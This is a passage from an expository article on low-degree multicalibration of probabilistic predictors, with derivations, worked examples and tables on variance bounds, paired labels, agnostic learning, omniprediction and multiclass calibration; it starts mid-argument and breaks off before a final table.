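The degree-2 test detects the problem because its value is −1/27 on the group x₁ = 1 and +1/27 on the group x₁ = 0. These values cancel over the whole population, so checking overall calibration does not reveal it. Calibrated multiaccuracy, which combines correct group averages with calibration over the population, therefore does not prevent a reversed ranking within a group.

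The variance bound would not have ruled out this predictor either, because it is weaker than the degree-2 test it is derived from. In the group x₁ = 1, the predictions have a variance of 1/36 and the true probabilities, which are all 0 or 1, have a variance of 1/4. The predictions satisfy the bound but still rank people backwards.

Degree 1 allows a range of multiaccurate predictors, one for each value a from 0 to 1/2 of the prediction at (0, 0). The group x₁ = 0 has an outcome rate of 1/2, so the prediction at (0, 1) must be 1 − a. In the group x₂ = 0, the people at (0, 0) outnumber those at (1, 0) by two to one and the outcome rate is 1/3, so the prediction at (1, 0) must be 1 − 2a. The group x₁ = 1 then fixes the prediction at (1, 1) at 2a, and the group x₂ = 1 adds no new condition. Setting a = 0 gives the true outcome rates, and a = 1/3 gives the regression's predictions.

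The covariance in the group x₁ = 1 is 1/4 − a, which is negative for every a above 1/4. At a = 1/2 the predictor gives 0 to everyone in that group who has the outcome and 1 to everyone who doesn't, yet it is perfectly multiaccurate.

For this family of predictors, the degree-2 tests on the groups x₁ = 0 and x₁ = 1 come to

a(1 − 2a)/3 and a(1 − 4a)/3.

The first is zero only at a = 0 and a = 1/2, and the second only at a = 0 and a = 1/4, so both are zero only at a = 0, the truth. A similar conclusion holds if the tests are only close to zero. The regression fails at any tolerance below 1/27, or about 0.037, and at a tolerance of 0.01 every multiaccurate predictor that passes has a < 0.033, so each of its predictions is within 0.07 of the truth.

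Degree 2 will rarely identify the truth completely. It does here because the four groups had already left only one number undetermined, and the two groups defined by x₁ rule out different values of that number. With only one group and risks of 0.7 and 0.3, both the truth and the constant prediction passed.

### What a tolerance leaves of the bounds

In practice the tests are never exactly zero, so each use of a test in the derivations adds an error of up to α/μ_c, the tolerance inside the group. The variance bound follows from the fact that E_c[(f* − f)²] cannot be negative. Replacing 2E_c[f f*] by 2E_c[f²] adds an error of at most 2α/μ_c, and the squares of the means of f* and f can differ by another 2α/μ_c, so the total error is at most 4α/μ_c. The table lists this and the other bounds that Gopalan and colleagues prove for degree 2.

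| Quantity within group c | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Var_c(f) | 0 | Var_c(f*) + 4α/μ_c |
| Cov_c(f, y) | Var_c(f) − 2α/μ_c | Cov_c(f*, y) + 6α/μ_c |
| E_c[f given y = 1] | E_c[f] − 2α/(μ_c E_c[f*]) | E_c[f* given y = 1] + 3α/(μ_c E_c[f*]) |

Some of these constants are larger than necessary. The paper gets 6α/μ_c by comparing the covariance with Var_c(f), then Var_c(f) with Var_c(f*), and adding the slack from both steps. A tighter bound follows from 2Cov_c(f, y) ≤ Var_c(f) + Var_c(f*), which holds because Var_c(f − f*) ≥ 0. Substituting Var_c(f) ≤ Cov_c(f, y) + 2α/μ_c gives Cov_c(f, y) ≤ Var_c(f*) + 2α/μ_c. The same argument lowers the 3 in the last row to 1.

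The bounds on the mean prediction among people with the outcome have an additional factor, E_c[f*], in the denominator. They divide the tolerance by μ_c E_c[f*], the share of the population who both belong to the group and have the outcome. If a group makes up 20% of the population and 10% of its members have the outcome, the tolerance is divided by 0.02. For rare outcomes, these bounds weaken much sooner than the bound on the variance.

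For large groups the slack is tolerable. In the earlier population with risks of 0.7 and 0.3, with α = 0.01 and the whole population as the group, the variance bound allows the predictions a variance of up to 0.08, compared with 0.04 for the true risks. Among predictors that give a and 1 − a, the most confident one that passes gives about 0.74 and 0.26, with a variance of 0.058. So a predictor that passes can still be somewhat overconfident, but far less than the one that predicts 1 and 0.

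For small groups the slack overwhelms the bound:

| Group's share of the population | Slack in the variance bound at α = 0.01 | α needed for a slack of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.00125 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 0.0005 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.00025 |
| 2% | 2 | 0.00005 |

Numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4. With α = 0.01 and a group that makes up 2% of the population, the bound allows the predictions a variance of up to 2 plus that of the true probabilities, which excludes nothing. The slack reaches 1/4 when the group's share falls to 16α, so at this tolerance the bound is uninformative for every group below 16% of the population. Gopalan and colleagues remark that their basic guarantee is meaningful only if the group's share, μ_c, is larger than α. The variance bound requires a share larger than 16α.

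The XOR example shows that the problem occurs with real predictors and is not just the result of a loose proof. If the group x₁ = 1 is only 2% of the population, with 1% at each of its two points and 49% at each of the other two, regression predicts 0.02 when x₂ = 0 and 0.98 when x₂ = 1. These predictions are nearly perfect for the other 98% of people. Inside the small group, however, everyone who gets 0.02 has the outcome and nobody who gets 0.98 does. The covariance between prediction and outcome in that group is −0.24, close to the minimum possible value of −0.25.

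Yet the degree-2 test on this group gives only −0.0094, so the predictor passes at α = 0.01. It also passes on the other three groups, and its average prediction is exactly right in all four. In a population of a million, 20,000 people would get predictions that are almost completely wrong, and the predictor would still pass both the degree-1 and degree-2 tests at this tolerance. Anyone who wants the guarantees to hold for a small group has to set α in proportion to the group's size or measure the errors inside the group, as Hébert-Johnson and her colleagues did.

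### Two labels per person

All the bounds so far leave the size of Var_c(f*) unknown, because one label per person cannot reveal the second moment of f*.

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved how severe this limitation is for individual predictions. Suppose a method produces an interval for each person's true probability, and the interval contains that probability at least 90% of the time for every possible population. If everyone's true probability is 1/2, the interval's average length must be at least 0.9, however large the sample. This is because the data cannot rule out a population in which every true probability is 0 or 1, so the interval must also contain the person's actual label at least 90% of the time.

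Barber's theorem applies when every combination of features has probability zero, so a sample never contains the same combination twice. A repeated combination would have several labels, which would provide information about f* that a single label does not.

We can get this information deliberately by collecting a second label for each person. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. The label is a doctor's opinion, and the model gives 50% to a large set of scans. All of these scans may be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it isn't. With one opinion per scan, half the opinions are yes and half are no in either case.

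If two doctors are asked independently about each scan, the four combinations of answers are equally common when all the scans are ambiguous, and the doctors always agree when all the scans are clear. Both doctors answer yes with probability f*² for a scan with true probability f*, so the share of scans with two yes answers estimates the average of f*². That average is 0.25 for the ambiguous scans and 0.5 for the clear ones.

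Higher-order calibration requires a predictor to output, for each set of people it does not distinguish, a whole distribution of probabilities that matches the actual distribution of f* in the set. Nobody can check this without f* itself, so Ahdritz et al. define a weaker version for data with k independent labels per person. If a predictor matches the k-label data to within ε, its estimate of the average of f*^i is within iε/2 of the truth for every i up to k. Two labels per person therefore give the second moment to within ε. Recovering the full distribution is harder. For a binary outcome, it adds an error of up to 1/√k, so reducing this added error to 0.1 could take 100 labels per person.

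This hierarchy and the low-degree one are both ordered by number of moments. With k labels per person, one can measure the first k moments of f*. Degree-k multicalibration needs only one label per person. It bounds the higher moments of the predictions by those of f*, but does not determine the higher moments of f* themselves.

Ahdritz and colleagues tested their method on 10,000 small photographs with at least 50 human labels each. They compared their model's estimate of each photograph's ambiguity with the spread of its labels, which they treated as the truth. The estimates improved as the method used more labels per photograph, with a significant gain beyond two.

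The case of two labels goes back to *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024), which trains a model to predict the first label, and then the second given the first. Seeing the first label changes the second prediction if the model has lumped together cases with different true probabilities, because the label is evidence about which case it came from, but not if the model already predicts the true probability. Let p be the predicted chance that the first label is 1, and q the predicted chance that the second is 1 given that the first was. If the model is calibrated on pairs, the variance of f* among the cases it cannot tell apart is p(q − p). For the X-rays this gives 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 if all the scans are ambiguous and 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25 if they are all clear-cut. Johnson and his co-authors point out that Barber's impossibility result does not apply to paired labels.

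The average of f*² over one group is easy to estimate by averaging the product of the two labels in each pair. Estimating it at every level of the prediction is harder, and without further assumptions the error may not shrink at all as the data grow. In *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) address this by adding a little random noise to the model's outputs, which makes the relationship between outputs and outcomes smooth. They then fit polynomials to the product of the two labels. With n pairs, the error in measuring how well the model's stated uncertainty matches the truth falls roughly as 1/√n, and they prove that no method can do better in this setting, apart from logarithmic factors.

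For a single group, two labels y₁ and y₂ reveal even more than the second moment of f*. They are independent given the features, and each averages to f*, so

E_c[(y₁ − f)(y₂ − f)] = E_c[(f* − f)²].

The average product of the two errors is the mean squared distance between the predictions and the truth, which cannot be determined from one label per person.

Second labels are unavailable for many of the predictions that motivated multicalibration. Several doctors can read the same scan, or several people label the same photograph, but Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge that a health outcome occurs only once per patient. A borrower likewise repays or defaults on a particular loan only once. In these cases the second moment of f* remains unknown, but the degree-2 inequality is a usable substitute for groups that are large compared with the tolerance.

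## What the quadratic test buys in prediction error and learning

Degree 2 also limits how far predictions can be from the true probabilities, compared with other models of the same outcome. A rival model is a function of the features with values between 0 and 1, so it can serve as a member c of the collection C. If f passes the degree-2 tests exactly and C contains the constant 1, then

E[(c − f*)²] = E[(f − f*)²] + E[(c − f)²], for every c in C.

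So f is at least as close to the truth as c, and the margin is the mean squared distance between the two models. Gopalan and colleagues prove this in an appendix to *Low-Degree Multicalibration*.

### The Pythagorean identity

The proof takes one expansion. Write c − f* as (c − f) + (f − f*) and square it. The cross term is

2E[(c − f)(f − f*)] = 2E[c(f − f*)] − 2E[f(f − f*)].

Up to sign, the first average on the right is the multiaccuracy test on c, and the second is the quadratic test (the one with weight f) on the whole population. Both are zero, so the cross term vanishes.

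This is Pythagoras's theorem with E[uv] as the dot product of two functions u and v, since the line from f to c meets the line from f to f* at a right angle. The same calculation works with the label y in place of f*, so the measured squared errors of c and f also differ by E[(c − f)²]. Anyone who trusts f to pass the tests can calculate this difference from the two sets of predictions, without labels.

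Multiaccuracy tests are linear in c, so the identity also holds for any weighted sum h of functions in C. If the tolerance is α and the absolute values of the weights add up to B, the squared error of f exceeds that of h by at most 2(B + 1)α.

Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, trace the result to an earlier paper that derived it from full multicalibration. Degree 2 is a much weaker assumption, but even that is more than the proof needs. It uses multiaccuracy and a single quadratic test, on the whole population, and ordinary least squares already passes both. Suppose f = Σ λ_c c is the weighted sum of functions in C with the smallest squared error. No change to any λ_c can reduce the error, so E[c(y − f)] = 0 for every c. Multiplying each of these equations by λ_c and adding them up gives E[f(y − f)] = 0. (This assumes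 that the fitted values stay between 0 and 1, since cutting them off at the ends can spoil the equalities.)

For a least-squares fit, then, the identity only confirms that no other weighted sum is more accurate, which is the criterion we used to choose the fit. It gives no reason to prefer degree 2 to linear regression, but it does distinguish both from multiaccuracy alone. The overconfident predictor that gives 1 and 0 where the true probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3 has a mean squared distance of 0.09 from the truth, while predicting 0.5 for everyone has 0.04.

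### Accuracy inside each group

Degree 2 repeats the quadratic test in every group, and this is where it goes beyond least squares. The proof works inside a group exactly as it does for the population, so for any constant a

E_c[(a − f*)²] = E_c[(f − f*)²] + E_c[(a − f)²].

In every group, f is at least as accurate as the best constant prediction for that group, which is the group's outcome rate. When a is that rate, the equation is the relation between Var_c(f) and Var_c(f*) that gave the variance bound. With a tolerance α, f's error can exceed the constant's by up to 4α/μ_c, so the comparison again means little for small groups.

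Regression offers no such protection. In the XOR example, where the outcome occurs when two binary features differ, the squared errors are as follows.

| | Share of population | Regression | Constant 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group x₁ = 0 | 2/3 | 1/9 | 1/4 |
| Group x₁ = 1 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 1/4 |
| Everyone | 1 | 2/9 | 1/4 |

Regression has a lower overall error than predicting the same number for everyone because it does well on the larger group. In the smaller group, its error is nearly twice that of the constant prediction.

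Beating a constant is a low bar. Suppose a hospital already has a risk score h and wants a new predictor that is no worse than h in any group. Degree 2 doesn't guarantee this, because a predictor that gives every member of a group the group's outcome rate passes both tests there, even if h is far more accurate. The hospital can fix this by adding the product c·h to the multiaccuracy tests for each group c. The cross term then vanishes inside the group for h as well, and

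E_c[(h − f*)²] = E_c[(f − f*)²] + E_c[(h − f)²].

With fifty groups and one old score, this takes fifty extra tests.

Guy Rothblum and Gal Yona showed in 2021 that one predictor can compete with a class of models in many groups at once, for losses more general than squared error. Their result follows from full multicalibration but not from multiaccuracy. Gopalan and colleagues suggested checking whether such proofs need full multicalibration. For squared error, degree 2 with the product tests is enough.

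### What a multiaccurate predictor reveals about the labels

Squared error is closely related to another measure, the correlation between a function h and the labels, which learning theorists define as

E[h(x)(2y − 1)].

The factor 2y − 1 is 1 for people with the outcome and −1 for the rest, and h takes values between −1 and 1. If h takes only the values −1 and 1, its correlation is the share of people it gets right minus the share it gets wrong, so a correlation of 1/2 means it is right for 75% of people. In this setting, the functions in C also take values between −1 and 1, and C contains the constant 1 and the negative of each of its members. Changing group markers from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1 at most triples the tolerance.

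A learning procedure is agnostic if it doesn't assume that any function in C explains the labels. There are two grades:

- A weak agnostic learner, with parameters ρ and β, returns a function with correlation at least β whenever some c in C has correlation at least ρ. The value of β can be much smaller than ρ.
- A strong agnostic learner returns a function whose correlation is within any chosen ε of the best in C.

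Boosting runs a weak learner many times on altered labels, which can raise the correlation to within about ρ of the best in C. It therefore produces a strong learner only if the weak learner works for arbitrarily small ρ.

The standard algorithm for multiaccuracy calls a weak agnostic learner repeatedly. In *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026) asked whether we can also go the other way and turn a multiaccurate predictor's predictions into a function that correlates with the labels. They found that this can be impossible even when some c in C has a correlation of 1/2 with them.

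The example has three features a, b and z, each equally likely to be 1 or −1. The outcome occurs if at least two of them are 1. Functions in C can use a and b but not z. The predictor applies the same rule with the sign of z reversed, so it always predicts 0 or 1.

The prediction is right when a and b agree, which settles the vote, and wrong when they differ and z decides the outcome. Each case covers half the population, and exactly half of the people predicted 1 have the outcome, as do exactly half of those predicted 0. No function of the prediction therefore correlates with the labels. The predictor is still perfectly multiaccurate, because without z nobody can tell when it wrongly predicts 1 from when it wrongly predicts 0. The single feature a, by comparison, matches the outcome for 75% of people.

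The example generalizes beyond majority votes. Casacuberta and colleagues construct a similar predictor for any C that a pseudorandom function can fool, meaning that the function is easy to compute but no member of C can distinguish it from coin flips.

The useless predictions still contain information for someone who can run the predictor on invented cases. The paper shows this for parities, functions that record whether an odd number of chosen bits are 1. Researchers widely believe that finding a hidden parity from noisy labels is infeasible, but anyone with a predictor that is multiaccurate over all parities, at a tolerance of up to 0.1, could do it by querying the predictor at points of their choice. This requires running a second learning algorithm, which a doctor or lender who sees only the prediction f(x) can't do.

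Multiaccuracy becomes useful once the best correlation ρ between a function in C and the labels is above 1/2, because 2f − 1 then has correlation at least 2ρ − 1 with the labels. This is easiest to see when the labels, the functions in C and the predictions 2f − 1 all take only the values −1 and 1. The best c disagrees with the labels for a fraction (1 − ρ)/2 of people, and by multiaccuracy it disagrees with the predictions equally often. The predictions and labels can therefore disagree for at most a fraction 1 − ρ of people, so their correlation is at least 1 − 2(1 − ρ) = 2ρ − 1.

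### Adding one quadratic test

The majority-vote predictor fails the quadratic test on the whole population by a wide margin. It predicts 1 for half the people, and half of those have the outcome, so the test value is 0.5 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.25. A derivation shows that passing this test is enough to rule out such failures.

Let h = 2f − 1. Then

h(2y − 1) − h² = 2(2f − 1)(y − f).

The right side averages to zero, because it combines the tests with weights 1 and f on the whole population. The correlation of h with the labels is therefore E[h²]. Now take the c with the best correlation, ρ. Multiaccuracy lets us replace the labels by the predictions, so ρ = E[c·h], and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ρ² ≤ E[c²]·E[h²] ≤ E[h²]. Together,

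E[h(2y − 1)] = E[h²] ≥ ρ².

With a tolerance α on each test, the bound drops by at most 10α. At α = 0.001, the bound is informative for any ρ above 0.1.

An appendix by Casacuberta and colleagues contains nearly the same calculation without mentioning the quadratic test. They split 2f − 1 into a weighted sum of functions in C and a remainder uncorrelated with all of them, then use multiaccuracy to show that the sum's correlation with the labels equals its own mean square. Finding the sum takes extra computation, its values can fall outside the range from −1 to 1, and small errors in the tests can add up across its terms. If f passes the quadratic test, the equality holds for 2f − 1 itself, so the sum isn't needed.

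The value ρ² is at least 2ρ − 1, since the difference is (1 − ρ)². More importantly, ρ² is positive for every positive ρ, so boosting can turn a procedure that produces such predictors into a strong learner if the tolerance is small enough. The same does not hold for a procedure that works only above some fixed ρ. Casacuberta and colleagues prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no general method can make such a procedure work at lower correlations.

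The paper also relates correlation to squared error. If h has correlation β with the labels, the predictor (1 + βh)/2 has squared error at most 1/4 − β²/4, where 1/4 is the error of always predicting 1/2. (The paper gives the improvement as 3β²/4, which would make the squared error negative at β = 1.) Conversely, a predictor whose squared error is γ below 1/4 yields a function with correlation at least 2γ. Finding a function correlated with the labels is therefore equivalent to finding a predictor with squared error below 1/4, which is why a test tied to squared error helps here.

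### Adding calibration over the whole population

Calibrated multiaccuracy gives ρ instead of ρ². Casacuberta and colleagues prove that if f is multiaccurate and calibrated over the population, then predicting the more likely outcome for each person, which is the sign of 2f − 1, is as good as the best function in C.

Calibration lets us replace y by f in any average weighted by a function of f. The sign of 2f − 1 is such a function, so its correlation with the labels is E|2f − 1|. Multiaccuracy gives ρ = E[c(2f − 1)] for the best c, which is at most E|2f − 1| because |c| ≤ 1. The sign therefore correlates with the labels at least as well as the best c does. If both conditions hold with tolerance τ, the sign's correlation is at least ρ − 4τ.

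Calibration makes the predictions worth acting on, which multiaccuracy alone does not, but it allows a predictor that always gives 1/2. Multiaccuracy rules out that predictor if C contains a function that correlates with the labels. The table shows the correlation that each standard guarantees.

| Best correlation in C | Multiaccuracy | With one quadratic test | With overall calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
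| 0.2 | none | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | none | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.8 |

The following example shows that a more careful derivation cannot close the gap between the last two columns. No use of a degree-2 predictor guarantees ρ, even if the predictor passes the quadratic test in every group. Let groups A and B each be half the population.

| Group | Share of the group | Prediction | True probability |
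|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| A | 10% | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| A | 10% | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| B | 80% | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| B | 10% | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| B | 10% | 0.26 | 0.02 |

The average prediction is right in both groups, at 0.58 in A and 0.42 in B. The quadratic test is also exactly zero in each. In A, for instance, it is

0.8 × 0.58 × (−0.06) + 0.1 × 0.42 × 0.24 + 0.1 × 0.74 × 0.24 = 0.

Guessing "yes" for everyone in A and "no" for everyone in B, without using the predictor, is right 58% of the time, a correlation of 0.16. The best rule that uses only the predictions is right 54.8% of the time, a correlation of 0.096. It does worse because exactly half of the people given 0.58 have the outcome, and the same holds for 0.42. Only the predictions 0.74 and 0.26 help, and they cover a tenth of the population.

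So degree-2 multicalibration gives weak agnostic learning, but not strong agnostic learning unless one then boosts the weak learner. The predictor in this example lacks overall calibration.

Calibration over the population also sharpens a result in complexity theory. Suppose every procedure of a certain size gets a yes/no function wrong on at least a fraction δ of inputs. Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995 that there is a hard core of inputs on which smaller procedures barely beat a coin flip. The core can contain a fraction 2δ of all inputs, the most possible, but the known construction from a multiaccurate predictor guarantees only δ.

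Casacuberta and colleagues reach 2δ with a calibrated predictor that passes the multiaccuracy tests with the extra weight 1/max(f, 1 − f), which emphasises predictions near 1/2. At each prediction value, their core contains all the inputs with the rarer answer and an equal total weight of inputs with the more common one. An earlier proof reached 2δ from full multicalibration, but it assumed that the function is hard even for procedures that combine about 1/(ε¹²δ⁶) functions from C, where ε is the advantage over a coin flip. The new proof reduces that number to about 1/(ε²δ²). When ε and δ are both 0.1, this is 10⁴ functions instead of 10¹⁸.

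### One predictor for many losses

People use predictions for decisions where errors have very different consequences, and they usually train a separate model for each decision. An omnipredictor makes this unnecessary. Let ℓ(y, t) be the loss from taking action t when the outcome is y. Given a prediction f, the user takes the action k(f) that would have the lowest expected loss if f were the true probability. For squared error, k(f) is f itself. In the umbrella example, the user carries the umbrella whenever f is at least 0.1. A predictor is an omnipredictor for a family of losses if, for each loss in the family, taking the action k(f) does nearly as well as the best function in C for that loss.

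The 2022 paper that introduced omnipredictors proved that full multicalibration is enough for every convex loss that doesn't change too fast. Dwork, Lin and colleagues give a compact version of the argument. Among people with the same prediction v, full multicalibration makes c uncorrelated with the outcome, so c has the same average for those with the outcome as for those without. Replacing c by its average at each v therefore can't increase a convex loss. The averaged function depends only on f, and when f is calibrated, no function of f does better than k(f).

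Gopalan, Hu and colleagues found a different route that often needs much less. It uses the simulated outcomes from outcome indistinguishability, which are 1 with probability f(x). For simulated outcomes, f is the true probability, so k(f) is at least as good as any c. It remains to show that neither loss changes much when we swap the simulated outcomes for real ones. Write

d(t) = ℓ(1, t) − ℓ(0, t)

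for the extra loss from action t when the outcome occurs. Swapping the outcomes changes the expected loss of an action t by E[d(t)(y − f)]. The argument therefore needs two kinds of test to be near zero:

- E[d(k(f))·(y − f)], a calibration test on the whole population with weight d(k(f));
- E[d(c(x))·(y − f)], a multiaccuracy test on the function d(c(x)).

These can be worked out for any given loss.

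| Loss | Action k(f) | Weight on the whole population | Function to test for each c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | f | 1 − 2f | 1 − 2c |
| Logistic loss | log-odds of f | minus the log-odds of f | −c |
| Umbrella | carry if f ≥ 0.1 | 0.9 below f = 0.1, −0.1 from there on | 0.9 − c |
| Fourth power of the error | a non-linear function of f | a non-linear function of f | 1 − 4c + 6c² − 4c³ |

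In the first three rows, the last column requires only multiaccuracy on C and the constant 1. Overall calibration covers the weights, since it applies to every bounded function of f. Calibrated multiaccuracy is therefore enough for squared error, logistic loss (with predictions kept away from 0 and 1) and the other losses of generalised linear models. If every c takes only two values, it is enough for any bounded loss, because any function of such a c is a constant plus a multiple of c.

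The fourth-power loss needs tests on c² and c³. Full multicalibration doesn't need them because the averaging argument works for any convex loss. Even full multicalibration can fail for nonconvex losses. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues handle those losses by requiring calibration and multiaccuracy on more functions of c, such as indicators of whether c(x) lies in a given interval.

Degree 2 contains the weights 1 and f, so it covers only squared error in this table. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a missing weight doesn't prove that the guarantee fails. But the guarantee does fail for two of the most common losses. In the example with groups A and B, rules based on a degree-2 predictor made more mistakes than guessing by group, so the predictor is not an omnipredictor for classification error.

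Logistic loss can go wrong more spectacularly. Suppose that 10% of people get a prediction of 1 and have a true probability of 0.9, 40% get 0.75 and have 0.8, and 50% get 0.5 and have 0.48. Both tests on the whole population are exactly zero:

−0.01 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 0 and −0.01 + 0.015 − 0.005 = 0.

But some people given a probability of 1 don't have the outcome, so the logistic loss is infinite, and a constant prediction would have done better.

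### Thresholds are enough

Omniprediction requires less than overall calibration. For any loss, the weight d(k(f)) never increases as f rises, because a user who thinks the outcome more likely will never switch to an action that is relatively worse when that outcome occurs. Such a weight is a combination of steps, each dropping at one threshold, so it is enough to check the average error among everyone with a prediction above v, for each v.

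This condition is called threshold calibration. It is weaker than a small ECE, which doesn't let errors at different prediction values cancel. The predictor for groups A and B fails it at the threshold 0.5, where the test comes to

0.45 × (0.5 − 0.58) + 0.05 × (0.98 − 0.74) = −0.024.

In 2025, Princewill Okoroafor, Robert Kleinberg and Michael Kim combined threshold calibration with multiaccuracy on the functions d(c(x)) to build omnipredictors from far fewer labelled examples than full multicalibration needs. Their predictors were randomised, so two people with identical features could get different predictions. In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026), Noarov and Roth removed the randomness without needing significantly more examples.

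Calibrated multiaccuracy is a better choice than degree 2 for someone who cares about many different decisions across a whole population, because it covers many losses, but it gives no guarantee for individual groups. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues left open whether it has any of the fairness properties of low-degree multicalibration. The XOR regression answers part of that question, since it satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy but is less accurate than a constant in one group. Degree 2 covers every group but only one loss, so neither standard implies the other.

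In recent work, Noarov and Roth also study panprediction, which requires the omniprediction guarantee to hold within each group. They show that fixed predictors can achieve it as efficiently as randomised ones. Degree-2 multicalibration with the product tests is panprediction for squared error alone.

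## Degrees above 2, and the errors that low degrees miss

Degree 2 compares the spread of the predictions in each group with the spread of the true probabilities. Degree 3 adds the weight f², degree 4 adds f³, and each new power extends the comparison by one moment. The higher moments put tighter limits on extreme predictions, but they do much less to limit errors that change direction from one prediction value to the next. Those errors can be large enough that the predictions rank people in the wrong order.

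### A bound for every power

Suppose that f passes the degree-k tests exactly. Then for every group c in C and every d from 2 to k,

E_c[f*^d] ≥ E_c[f^d] ≥ E_c[f*] · E_c[f^(d−1)].

Gopalan and colleagues prove the left inequality by repeating the degree-2 argument with Hölder's inequality, a more general form of Cauchy–Schwarz. The test with weight f^(d−1) gives E_c[f^d] = E_c[f^(d−1) f*], and Hölder's inequality separates the two factors:

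E_c[f^(d−1) f*] ≤ (E_c[f^d])^((d−1)/d) · (E_c[f*^d])^(1/d).

Replacing the left side by E_c[f^d] and dividing by the first factor on the right gives (E_c[f^d])^(1/d) ≤ (E_c[f*^d])^(1/d). Raising both sides to the power d gives E_c[f^d] ≤ E_c[f*^d], which completes the proof.

The right-hand inequality follows from multiaccuracy alone. Since f^(d−1) and f rise together, the average of their product is at least the product of their averages, and multiaccuracy gives E_c[f] = E_c[f*]. Together with the test, the inequality implies that f^(d−1) has nonnegative covariance with the outcome in every group.

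With a tolerance α, the left inequality has a slack of dα/μ_c and the right one a slack of α/μ_c. The factor d is easiest to see from a different proof. A convex function φ lies above its tangent lines, so

φ(f*) ≥ φ(f) + φ′(f)(f* − f),

where φ′ is the slope of φ. If φ is a polynomial of degree k or less, then φ′(f) is a combination of degree-k weights. The last term therefore averages to zero in the group, and E_c[φ(f)] ≤ E_c[φ(f*)]. For φ(t) = t^d the slope is d·t^(d−1), so the error of the test enters d times. This argument covers every convex polynomial up to degree k, and not just the powers. Exact calibration within the group would give the same inequality for every convex function.

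The third and fourth moments mostly add a limit on how many people can get extreme predictions. The share of a group with a prediction of t or more is at most E_c[f^d]/t^d, because f^d is at least t^d for each of these people. Suppose that nobody in a group has a true probability above 0.3. The table shows the largest share of the group that could get a prediction of 0.9 or more, according to the bound for each moment.

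| Moment d | Exact tests | α/μ_c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 1.2% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 8.9% |

With exact tests, each degree cuts the share to a third. With a tolerance of 0.01 inside the group, nearly all of the gain comes from degree 3, and the fifth moment gives a worse bound than the fourth because the slack grows with d.

Degree 4 also gives a bound that covers both high and low predictions. The function (t − p)⁴ is convex, so if p is the group's outcome rate, the average of (f − p)⁴ cannot exceed the average of (f* − p)⁴. The function (t − p)³ is not convex, so degree 3 gives no such bound and doesn't limit how skewed the predictions are. For example, if the true probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 equally often, a predictor may give 0.4 to everyone at 0.3 or 0.5, and 0.7 to the rest. This predictor is perfectly calibrated and passes at every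 degree, but its predictions are skewed while the true probabilities are symmetric.

### Moments of the outcome itself

*Moment Multicalibration for Uncertainty Estimation* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2020) has a similar name but studies a different idea. It considers outcomes that can take any value in a range, such as a patient's blood pressure after taking a drug. Patients with the same features will have different blood pressures, and the aim is to predict not only the mean of those blood pressures but also their variance and higher moments. In low-degree multicalibration, the moments instead describe how the probabilities f and f* vary from person to person.

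Variances are harder to calibrate than means because a group's variance isn't generally the average of its members' variances. Jung and colleagues give the example of two equally common types of people, one whose outcome is always 0 and one whose outcome is always 1. Each type has variance 0, but the two together have variance 1/4, so predicting a variance of 0 for everybody is wrong for the population even though it is right for each person. The paper therefore compares variances only among people with the same predicted mean, since moments do average over sets with equal means.

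The predicted moments can be used to build a prediction interval that holds within each group. If m is the predicted kth central moment for an even k, the outcome lies within (m/δ)^(1/k) of the predicted mean with probability at least 1 − δ, averaged over the people in the group who got the same predictions. For a normally distributed outcome with a standard deviation of 0.1, using the variance gives a 95% interval of ±0.45, and using the fourth moment gives ±0.28.

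None of this helps with a yes/no outcome, because the mean of the labels determines their variance. Gopalan and colleagues stress that, with enough data, one can estimate the moments of a real-valued outcome to any precision, unlike the higher moments of f*.

### More than two outcomes

With l possible outcomes, a prediction is a list of probabilities f₁, …, f_l that add up to 1, and y_i is 1 if outcome i occurs and 0 otherwise. Degree 2 tests

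E[c(x) · f_j(x) · (y_i − f_i(x))]

for every pair of outcomes i and j, including i = j. Adding these tests over j gives the multiaccuracy test for outcome i, because the f_j add up to 1.

For ten outcomes this makes 100 tests per group, or 110 if we want the multiaccuracy tests to hold at the same tolerance. Degree 3 replaces f_j with products of two predictions and needs 550 tests per group. Full multicalibration divides the space of predictions into cells. With intervals of width 0.1 for each of ten outcomes, the paper's bound is 10¹⁰ cells, but only about 185,000 can contain a prediction because the probabilities must add up to 1. Most of those would still hold too few people to test, and the number of labels needed for full calibration grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

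The pairs with i ≠ j keep the predictor's own estimate of its confusion matrix accurate within each group. Suppose a set of images is one third cats, one third dogs and one third foxes, and a predictor assigns probability 1 to "dog" for every cat, "fox" for every dog and "cat" for every fox. It is multiaccurate on the whole set because it gives each label to a third of the images. Yet it is wrong on every image, while its own estimate of its accuracy is 100%. Degree 2 rules this out because the estimate E_c[f_i f_j] is symmetric in i and j, so in every group the predictor must mistake cats for dogs about as often as dogs for cats.

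Practitioners often use class-wise calibration, which checks each outcome separately. For example, a fifth of the images that get a probability of 0.2 for "cat" should be cats. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum point out in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) that a predictor can pass this check and still be miscalibrated on a question as simple as whether the image shows a cat or a dog. The following predictor is an example. Each cell lists the probabilities of cat, dog, car and boat.

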